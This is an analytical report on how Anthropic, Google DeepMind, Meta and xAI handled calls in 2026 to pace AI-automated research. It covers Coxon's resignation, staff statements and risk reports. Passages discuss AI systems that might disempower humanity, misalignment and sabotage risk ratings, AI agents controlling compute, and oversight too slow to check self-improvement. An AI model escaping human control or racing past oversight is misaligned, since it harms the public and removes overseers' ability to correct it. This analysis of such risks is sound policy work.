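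If the threshold counts only the speed-up due to AI, the estimate of 1.7 is a little below the required doubling, which fits Anthropic's statement that it relied on expectations. But the estimate is too uncertain to show that the company had not already crossed the threshold. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable for a document on self-improving AI, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

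After reading METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace a lab's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Kaplan had said the decision on whether to let AI train itself could come as early as 2027.

The filing and the essays also differ in tone. Mowshowitz thought the original October filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, as if the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. He put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company with commitments that large can afford to start one training run six weeks late, but it would find a long pause in releases much harder to explain to shareholders.

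### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

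According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They can't all have wanted Anthropic to slow down, and some may have objected mainly to its claim to be more responsible than its rivals. Nolan reported that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the market debut, and that they did have a specific demand, a ban on recursive self-improvement.

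Anthropic's documents support much of the accusation. The company has described the danger in detail, and its business plan depends on automating its research. Amodei answers that self-improvement is a matter of degree. It ranges from using a model to write data-filtering code to what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. He wrote that full RSI would be dangerous and ill-advised for any company to pursue. The distinction is sensible, but Anthropic has not said where in that range it would stop, and the only fixed limit it has announced so far is the 14-day wait.

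### The case for staying at the frontier

Amodei believes that the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI, and that a careful company at the front can change how the others behave. He calls this the Race to the Top. As an example, he described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which Anthropic practices had attracted them. He wrote that after a few candidates had done so, those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice. He admitted that although leading gives a company more influence, it also speeds up the whole field.

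Amodei had conceded in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz used this to argue that Anthropic could have much of the influence on its rivals while doing less to accelerate AI. He also thought the standards Anthropic was pulling its rivals toward were still far too low. If he is right, a rival that copies Anthropic's safety practices becomes somewhat more careful but is still building something nobody can control.

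A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic with a hypothetical in which things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if another company does. If somebody will build it quickly regardless, the commenter argued, Anthropic makes the world less safe by dropping out. The commenter chose the percentages to illustrate the logic and had no way to measure the real chances. A lab's leaders are also likely to overestimate how much safer the world is if their lab is the one building AI.

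The calculation leaves out the possibility that nobody builds it quickly. The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. Its forecasters would have research resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown by American companies alone would not be enough. Amodei seems to believe that less time would be enough, and he insists that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first.

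Amodei rejected a pause but added, in the same sentence, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Ortutay (2026) quoted the full passage in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This condition depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, whereas the company's 2023 promise to pause was tied to written requirements for safeguards.

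### What binds the company

Amodei publishes his essays on his own website, but they are company announcements wherever he wrote that "we" had delayed a training run or moved staff. He presents his views on China and on how much time alignment needs as his own, but no one at Anthropic has more power to turn them into policy. Kaplan's interviews are further from commitments than Amodei's essays. He spoke for the company when he explained the February revision, and in the Guardian interview he warned the public but did not commit Anthropic to any action.

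Anthropic has acted on most of what Amodei announced, a better record since September than its withdrawn promise would suggest. But it has not written the November measures into its safety policy, so it can still end them at will. The July 8 version of the policy was still in force on December 2, and Amodei said only that he hoped to formalise the new steps over time.

Neither man appears to have suffered personally for speaking, whereas Jacob Coxon had given up his job to make a harsher version of the same warning. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest share sale on record, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the delay became public. Investors may have liked the caution or concluded that six weeks would make little difference.

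Anthropic will decide in January whether its security and alignment are good enough to start the run. Outside evaluators will be working there at the time, but Amodei gave them the role of verifying and reporting, not deciding whether to go ahead.

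## Senior scientists at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta did not endorse the July 2026 petition, although senior scientists at both companies signed it. Staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seem not to have signed it. Outsiders could compare the signatures of Anthropic and OpenAI employees with statements from those companies, but they have had to infer the positions of Google, Meta and xAI from essays, interviews and product launches.

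### The signers at Google DeepMind

The most senior Google employees on the launch list were Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads its work on AI safety and alignment. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, was not among the prominent names at the top of that list. SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* lists him among more than 1,300 signers, so he apparently signed later. Legg has long expected fast progress, and in 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

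Some of their colleagues explained why they had signed. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years testing what AI models can do, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the recent pace was still "a shock". According to Mowshowitz, Neel Nanda, another DeepMind researcher, thought a coordinated change of pace might be needed and would take preparation.

Google itself took no public position on the petition, though it did take one on a related subject that month. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* lists Google and Meta among the companies that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied behind the open-weights letter. Google has not said why it stayed out of the pacing debate. It may have done so because DeepMind is one unit of a large public company, and a statement about slowing AI would also affect the company's search and cloud businesses.

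Fear of management probably doesn't explain why so few Google employees signed. In 2018, thousands protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract expire, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

Dragan signed the petition on her own behalf, and Google evidently still chose her to explain its safety work. In October she and Raluca Ada Popa wrote the post on Google's official blog about the safety of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

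### Demis Hassabis on slowing down

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said that somewhat slower progress than he was predicting might be good for society, but that it would take coordination. He told Bloomberg there that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. Taking this position did not require him to change anything at DeepMind, since nobody expected that condition to be met soon.

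He and Legg had also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. It did not mention the pace of AI development.

Hassabis made a more practical proposal on July 14, two weeks before the petition. He wanted an industry-funded "Frontier AI Standards Body", overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but the reviews could later become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems. Because a model that failed could be held back, the proposal comes close to the position that a lab should slow down when a model fails a safety test. But like other release controls, it would do little about automated research inside a lab.

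Three weeks later, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of the Gemini models, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity, though his new role gave him less direct control over those steps.

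There is no evidence that Hassabis lost the job because of his views on pace. Nolan said the change formally completed a shift away from day-to-day management that had already begun. Google also had commercial reasons to reorganise, since its next flagship model was months late and several leading researchers had left for rivals. Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reported that Pichai said the changes would accelerate progress towards AGI.

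Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had backed limits on military AI in a personal capacity, left at the same time. He co-founded Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning and other fields. Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company would leave the team freer to make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power, although its employees had asked a week earlier for tools to pace automated AI research.

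### Two accounts of self-improvement at DeepMind

Kavukcuoglu announced Argon on September 30 in his Google blog post *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google at first limited access to security experts and selected partners, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור* (2026). President Trump had gathered AI executives to sign a joint safety agreement two days before the announcement, so the restriction may partly reflect government influence as well as Google's own caution.

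In October Google published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a long safety assessment of the model. It found that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some components of this R&D "are getting automated, but humans remain involved."

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reported that an internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

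On November 29 the Financial Times published an interview in which Kavukcuoglu gave self-improvement much more credit. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he described it as "a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities". *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) uses the phrase "a significant factor". Both are paraphrases, so neither adjective is strong evidence of how much credit he gave it.

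Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI systems were helping researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu thought this had improved the models and sped up their release. He did not claim that the process ran by itself, and he said people would keep overseeing it.

These statements conflict less than they seem to, because a lab can automate much of its work without speeding up much overall. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 20 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding five times faster, it takes four days and the whole project takes 84. The lab now works only about 19% faster, because the remaining work, such as choosing ideas and waiting for training runs to finish, takes as long as before. An increase of that size would be hard to pick out in an index that rises unevenly anyway.

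AI can also be a major factor in progress that isn't accelerating. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate.

Kavukcuoglu was also talking partly about release dates. Google released four Gemini 4 models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between October 13 and November 18. Each balanced speed and depth differently, and a lab can produce several variants of a model quickly without advancing its best capabilities as quickly.

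The explanations for Argon itself are harder to reconcile. In October Google attributed the model's unusually good score to computing power and organisation, but in November Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for the whole run of releases that began with Argon. He may have been thinking mainly of the three later models; if not, the company changed its explanation in less than seven weeks.

The two statements also had different audiences. A finding of rapid acceleration in a safety report would prompt demands for stronger safeguards, whereas investors and recruits reading the Financial Times might be glad to hear that Google was catching up in self-improvement. Google therefore had a reason to be cautious in the report and enthusiastic in the newspaper, though both statements could be true.

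Independent evidence from October fits the safety report better. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one in a recent human-written paper that the agents had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. This early result covers a single invention, and it measures whether AI can do a whole project alone, not how much it can help a skilled team. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, shows that such help can matter a great deal.

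Most likely, AI was doing a large and growing share of DeepMind's research work but had not yet made the whole process much faster when Google wrote its report. If Kavukcuoglu meant that AI was now making capabilities themselves advance faster, the October finding was already out of date. Google could settle the question by publishing its capability index for the later models.

The answer matters for pacing because the petition's signers feared this kind of acceleration. Kavukcuoglu's assurance about human oversight resembles Amodei's opposition to "full RSI" and leaves a similar gap, because people can oversee a process that is too fast for them to check properly. AI agents already controlled part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

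### Shengjia Zhao and Mark Zuckerberg

Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote in his comment on the petition that society might not be ready for the rate of progress, and that frontier labs were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. He expected this to bring unprecedented social and safety risks, and wanted "responsibility and thoughtfulness" to drive development. He did not ask Meta or anyone else to slow down beyond what the petition requested.

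On July 28, the day the petition launched, the Wall Street Journal published an opinion piece by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to SmarterX's summary, he argued that the defining question is who gets to use superintelligence, not whether it arrives. He presented "personal superintelligence", meaning very powerful AI available to everyone, as protection against a few companies and governments controlling such AI.

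Zhao and Zuckerberg agreed that AI far more capable than people might be near. Zhao emphasised the danger that it would arrive before society was ready, and Zuckerberg emphasised the danger that too few people would control it. Someone could consistently want AI to develop slowly and then spread widely, because the petition was about how labs automate research and Zuckerberg's article was about who gets the results.

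The two aims can conflict. An agreement to slow down is easier to verify when only a few companies can build frontier models, but Zuckerberg fears that concentration. Open-weight models make a slowdown harder still. When he first set out his idea of personal superintelligence in July 2025, Zuckerberg acknowledged some of the risk in releasing such models, writing that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open.

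Zuckerberg's article is the better guide to what Meta will do, because he runs the company and controls most of its shareholder votes. But Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research, and Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk, signed the petition as well as Zhao. Meta declined to comment on the petition and has not said whether anyone there approved Zhao's statement. It has not publicly disciplined him for it, so he seems to have been free to sign a request that the company would not support.

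Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's chief executive, said that Meta had not voluntarily submitted its models for outside evaluation. If he is right, Meta had not taken this modest step toward making its development easier to check, whatever its chief scientist thought about the risks.

### Yann LeCun's dissent at Meta

Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known scientist, argued for years that fears about advanced AI were exaggerated. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded Meta's AI research lab in 2013 and later became the company's chief AI scientist. In March 2023 he refused to sign the open letter asking for a six-month pause, and in April he and the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued against the pause in a public discussion. In June he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous".

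When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and warned that controlling machines much smarter than humans was urgent, LeCun replied on X that nobody yet had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. The comparison has held up poorly, since about two years later an internal OpenAI model made advances on ten major open problems in mathematics, according to Axios. But LeCun was talking mainly about understanding the physical world and planning actions in it, and success in mathematics doesn't prove that a system can do either.

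LeCun's views on risk suited Meta, which was releasing its models openly and did not want a pause. His disagreement with the company was technical. He thought that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, would not lead to human-level intelligence, and he publicly advised students not to work on them while Meta was spending billions of dollars on its Llama models. He preferred world models, which learn how the physical world behaves so that they can predict the results of an action.

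In 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work to pursue superintelligence. It hired Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, to lead the effort, and LeCun began reporting to him. Zuckerberg named Zhao chief scientist of the new superintelligence lab, so for several months Meta had two chief scientists with very different ideas about what its models could become.

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year to start a company working on world models, with Meta as a partner. He later told the Financial Times that some people at Meta would probably have liked him to stop saying publicly that language models were a dead end for superintelligence. Meta had tolerated this for years, perhaps partly because he was famous, but by the end he had lost most of his influence over its main research programme.

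LeCun would probably have said yes if asked in a survey whether he disagreed with Meta's approach to AI. A safety researcher who wanted Meta to slow down might have given the same answer. The number of dissenters is therefore weak evidence of support for pacing unless one also knows what they want changed.

### xAI and the missing signatures

Mowshowitz wrote that SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, was the one company "conspicuously missing" from the petition. The signers generally came from a small group of employers, and even Microsoft and Amazon, which are much larger than xAI, supplied only a handful. xAI had also lost most of its founding team by then. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, among other things.

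Musk has said more about slowing down than xAI's scientists have. He signed the March 2023 pause letter and backed Amodei's call for pacing. As chief executive, he could make pacing company policy, but he announced xAI less than four months after the letter appeared, so outsiders have little reason to assume he will.

At least one xAI employee has lost his job after a public comment, though it wasn't about safety. In February 2025, Benjamin De Kraker posted on X his ranking of AI models for coding, which placed xAI's unreleased Grok 3 behind several OpenAI models. By his account, the company told him to delete the post or be fired because it considered his mention of Grok 3 confidential. He resigned instead. Another engineer, Sulaiman Ghori, left in January 2026, days after discussing xAI's work on a podcast, but he did not say the interview was the reason.

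An employer may legitimately stop staff from revealing unreleased products, but De Kraker said xAI had already talked about Grok 3 in public. A colleague who saw what happened might reasonably have decided that any public comment about the company was risky.

That possibility makes the lack of signatures weak evidence about what xAI's staff believe. For example, a hypothetical lab might have 1,000 employees, of whom either 100 or 500 support a petition. If staff are nervous, each supporter might have only a 1 in 500 chance of signing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody signs is about 82% with 100 supporters and about 37% with 500. Someone who initially thought the two levels of support equally likely should therefore, after seeing no signatures, give the lower one a probability of only about 69%.

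If each supporter independently had a 5% chance of signing, 100 supporters would produce no signatures less than 1% of the time, so an empty list would be strong evidence of fewer than 100 supporters. But employees also influence one another. A few early signatures can lead to many more, and a lab where everyone hesitates to go first may have none despite widespread support. Amodei's signature removed much of that hesitation at Anthropic, but no one of similar rank signed at xAI.

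## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed but stayed

On the evening of September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives." Researchers had left labs with similar warnings before, but this time Anthropic's head of alignment science, who stayed in his job, replied publicly that Coxon was right.

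### What Coxon said about the two companies

Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge and spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, The Bhutanese's reprint of his interview with Time magazine, points out that many of the best-known researchers who had quit with public warnings had worked on safety, while Coxon had helped build the capabilities he was warning about.

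He criticised the two companies for different reasons. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He called this a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack."

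Coxon's case against Anthropic was mostly a prediction about what competition would do to it, based on a short time at the company. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (Mills (2026), in *Scoop*). He did not accuse it of any particular lapse, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that he did not say either company's safety work was fake.

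No single discovery made him leave. He told Time that AI development was obviously speeding up and was not under control. His evidence that it was speeding up came largely from mathematics. OpenAI had just announced that roughly 10,000 of its agents, running for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. As evidence that development was not under control, he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in. He told the Wall Street Journal that people could lose effective control of events by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*.

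### From the petition to the exit

Six weeks earlier, Coxon had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI progress later and did not blame any company. In September, he blamed two companies by name and wrote that preventing a global race might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities."

He had not given up on the petition's approach. In the same thread he wrote that warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between US labs "more viable," but he did not think they were on track to prevent a global race. He told Time that, at a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. This demand is much smaller than a ban on improving capabilities, since companies could still make better models by slower means. Fortune (2026) complained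 that posts like his leave the public unsure what to do next. Coxon suggested remedies, but he did not say who would enforce a ban or what would end it.

Coxon had also changed his audience. The petition's signers wrote to Washington, but he ended his thread by asking other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

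Coxon lost his Anthropic shares by resigning. He told Mills that employees have to stay six months before any of their equity vests, and that he left two months short of that. He said he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still owned equity in OpenAI, but a ban of the kind he described would probably hurt that investment. The Next Web reported that he was leaving the industry.

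### Why the thread spread so far

Coxon's first post had more than 90 million views within 24 hours, according to Time, and 115 million by the evening of September 9, when Mills published her interview. Fortune counted over 150 million on September 10, and the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported 169 million by September 13. One person can account for several views, so the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) probably went too far in saying that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight.

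Jan Leike's 2024 thread about OpenAI made a similar complaint and drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributed much of the difference to timing. Americans had turned against the industry over data centres during 2026, and in a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing. The launch of Coxon's thread was also well prepared. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, which paddo considered an ordinary press embargo.

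Mowshowitz, quoted by paddo, called the reaction a preference cascade, in which people who already hold a belief reveal it once they see others do so. Lichtenberg considered whether it was an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Mowshowitz's explanation fits Coxon's colleagues better, since some had worked on the danger for years. Either could explain the millions of views, which are not evidence that Coxon was right.

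Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell," and Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister in Britain, proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI development when Coxon resigned.

### The replies from Hubinger and Marks

Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead, reposted the thread within hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to."

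As in Pachocki's essay, the pronouns matter. Hubinger introduced the 10% with "I personally think," so it was his own estimate, not Anthropic's. When he wrote that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, he might have meant Anthropic, its staff or AI researchers in general. The Next Web presented him as saying that the company was not on a path to finding a plan, which is stronger than what he wrote. His phrase "not clearly on track" leaves open the possibility of finding one.

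Nobody can measure the chance of an event that has never happened, and serious researchers disagree widely about this one. Hubinger's number is not unusual in the field, though it was new to hear it from the person responsible for addressing the problem at a frontier lab. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

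Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on ways to oversee AI, posted his own thread, saying he was writing in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years. He said companies keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In his view, researchers had no reliable way to align the systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

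Two members of OpenAI's safety staff also wrote, in a personal capacity, that labs should slow down, according to paddo. OpenAI declined to comment to several news organisations.

### Whether people worry more in private

Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Axios gave a similar account in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Its reporters had talked to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked." Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified. In mid-September, Dario Amodei said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks, and CBS News used the remark as the headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

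The leaders' public statements were already alarming, so it is easy to exaggerate the gap between what they said in public and in private. When the journalist Taylor Lorenz dismissed Coxon's thread as "sanctimonious doomer posting," Coxon answered that people only had to look at what the chief executives had said in public. Altman and Amodei had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so their belief in the danger was no secret, though executives may well talk about it more often and more emotionally among colleagues.

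Coxon's evidence is also better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. He told Time that people at Anthropic debated these risks openly. OpenAI staff were more guarded, partly because they feared leaks, and he found it harder to tell what the company's executives really thought. Coxon, Benton and the Axios reporters heard from people who chose to talk to them, and the most worried employees are probably the most likely to do that.

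Marks made a more specific claim, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If this is true, it could be because senior staff see more unreleased results, which would make their concern informative. But many senior people at Anthropic joined early because they were already worried about AI, and senior people anywhere may feel safer voicing concern. The best-known researchers signed the July petition at a higher rate than other staff, which fits all three explanations. An anonymous survey of several labs that recorded rank, joining date and access to unreleased models could help separate them.

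### Low risk now and more than 10% within a decade

On August 14, less than four weeks before Hubinger's post, Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report covering February to July 2026, in which it rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low." A reader of both could reasonably wonder whether the company or its alignment lead was being misleading.

Anthropic's Risk Reports assess the company's existing systems with the safeguards in place at the time, whereas Hubinger was talking about superintelligence that any developer might build over the next ten years. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about recursive self-improvement. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill* (2026) reported that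 Coxon agreed today's AI was safe for people to use.

Suppose, for illustration, that "low" meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe every six months. If the risk never changed, it would add up to about 2% over ten years. To reach 10%, the average six-month risk would have to be about five times higher. Someone could therefore accept Anthropic's rating for the summer of 2026 and share Hubinger's estimate, provided they expected later models, including other companies' models, to be much more dangerous.

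Anthropic's ratings had started to move in that direction. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that that summer's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Hubinger was one of the report's two internal reviewers, so he knew how the company made these judgements. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary for security specialists, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August. It also rated the risk from automated research "low," but with less confidence than before, because models had reached the top of its best tests, which could no longer show how much more capable each new model was.

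There are also reasons to be careful with the rating for current models. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it had not noticed earlier. In May, METR had examined the section on automated research in the company's February report, with access to some non-public material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding that the risk was very low. This criticism of the argument does not imply that METR thought the risk was high. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful that the company had volunteered so much bad news in August and found the document moderately reassuring, provided Anthropic had not left out the worst of it.

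Even if the rating is correct, it is of limited use for a decision about pace. Knowing that a company's existing models pose a low risk does little to settle whether the company should let them build the next one.

### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic's official answer was much milder than its employees'. A spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about unprecedented risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and said the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way for companies to pace "how we release powerful models."

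That last phrase covers only releases, whereas Coxon objected to the race to train self-improving systems in the first place.

In a CNN interview on September 13, Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. In his essay on pacing, published a day earlier, he shared Coxon's fears about self-improvement but rejected a halt to training. Paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing." That verdict now looks too harsh, since Anthropic has let in outside evaluators and delayed a training run, but it is hard to tell whether Coxon influenced either decision.

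### Benton and Sharma

Joe Benton had left Anthropic about eleven days before Coxon's thread appeared, but press accounts of the resignation often listed him among the Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon, because he had called the thread "broadly accurate." He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that he was about to join METR and that Coxon's resignation had made him want to say more about his reasons for leaving.

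Benton shared most of Coxon's fears, including that the companies' systems could permanently disempower humanity within a few years. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. But he had a more modest idea of success than Coxon, and thought that even holding progress at its present speed, instead of the much faster pace the companies wanted, "could be a win." He was optimistic about the technical tools for doing this, but thought that political will and legal cover under competition law were missing.

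He doubted that the political will would appear while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening at the frontier. A lab could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He therefore wanted companies to disclose how fast their models' capabilities were improving and how far self-improvement had progressed, to report near misses as well as accidents, and to let independent assessors check their safety frameworks against minimum standards.

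Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned on February 9 with a letter that drew about 1 million views and is sometimes grouped with Coxon's thread. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril "from a whole series of interconnected crises," of which AI was only one, Gizmodo reported. He also described how hard it is for an organisation to let its values govern what it does, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Resigns, Warning ‘The World Is in Peril’*, and said he planned to study poetry. Sharma was complaining about working life at a lab, and perhaps about Anthropic in particular, but his letter is poor evidence of a dispute over speed.

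### Bengio's case for leaving

A month after Coxon resigned, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave too in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter published by Transformer on October 8. He wrote that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe whatever let him keep doing the work he loved. He asked lab employees to think honestly about whether they wanted to take part in work that could be bringing humanity closer to disaster.

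Coxon accepted that there are real reasons to stay, above all that people inside have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough, partly because those efforts can conflict with getting the next model ready to ship. He also did not expect the people in charge to fix this. The week before, Altman and Amodei had given speeches at the UN Security Council that were very similar to his, but he thought they were not acting like leaders who believed they had a choice.

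Bengio then rejected the usual justifications for racing, which are that the US must reach self-improving AI before China and that each company must get there before less scrupulous rivals. He argued that no country or company is prepared to build such AI safely, and he did not expect governments to regulate in time. If neither companies nor governments will slow the race, employees are left to decide for themselves whether to take part. He suggested LawZero as an alternative, the nonprofit he founded in 2025, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, but he wrote that it lacked time "and people like you."

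Bengio was therefore recruiting as well as arguing, though he was open about it. His case is weaker when it moves from what companies should do to what their employees should do. Even if no company should be building superintelligence, a company does not necessarily become safer when its most worried employees leave.

### The case for staying

Those who stayed have mostly defended their choice in brief remarks. Hubinger outlined an argument for staying when he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet. If the problem is unsolved and the models are coming anyway, someone has to work on it, and the most capable models are inside the labs.

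Benton reported a second argument from friends who do safety research at AI companies. They feel that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He had taken a middle course by moving to METR, an outside evaluator, but METR can't hire everyone and depends on companies for access.

Colleagues told Coxon that the race was happening, so the best they could do was make their own part of it as safe as possible. To him, this sounded more like resignation to the race than an argument. Bengio quoted this passage in his letter as a reason to leave, since he thinks the race continues partly because so many capable people have decided that it will.

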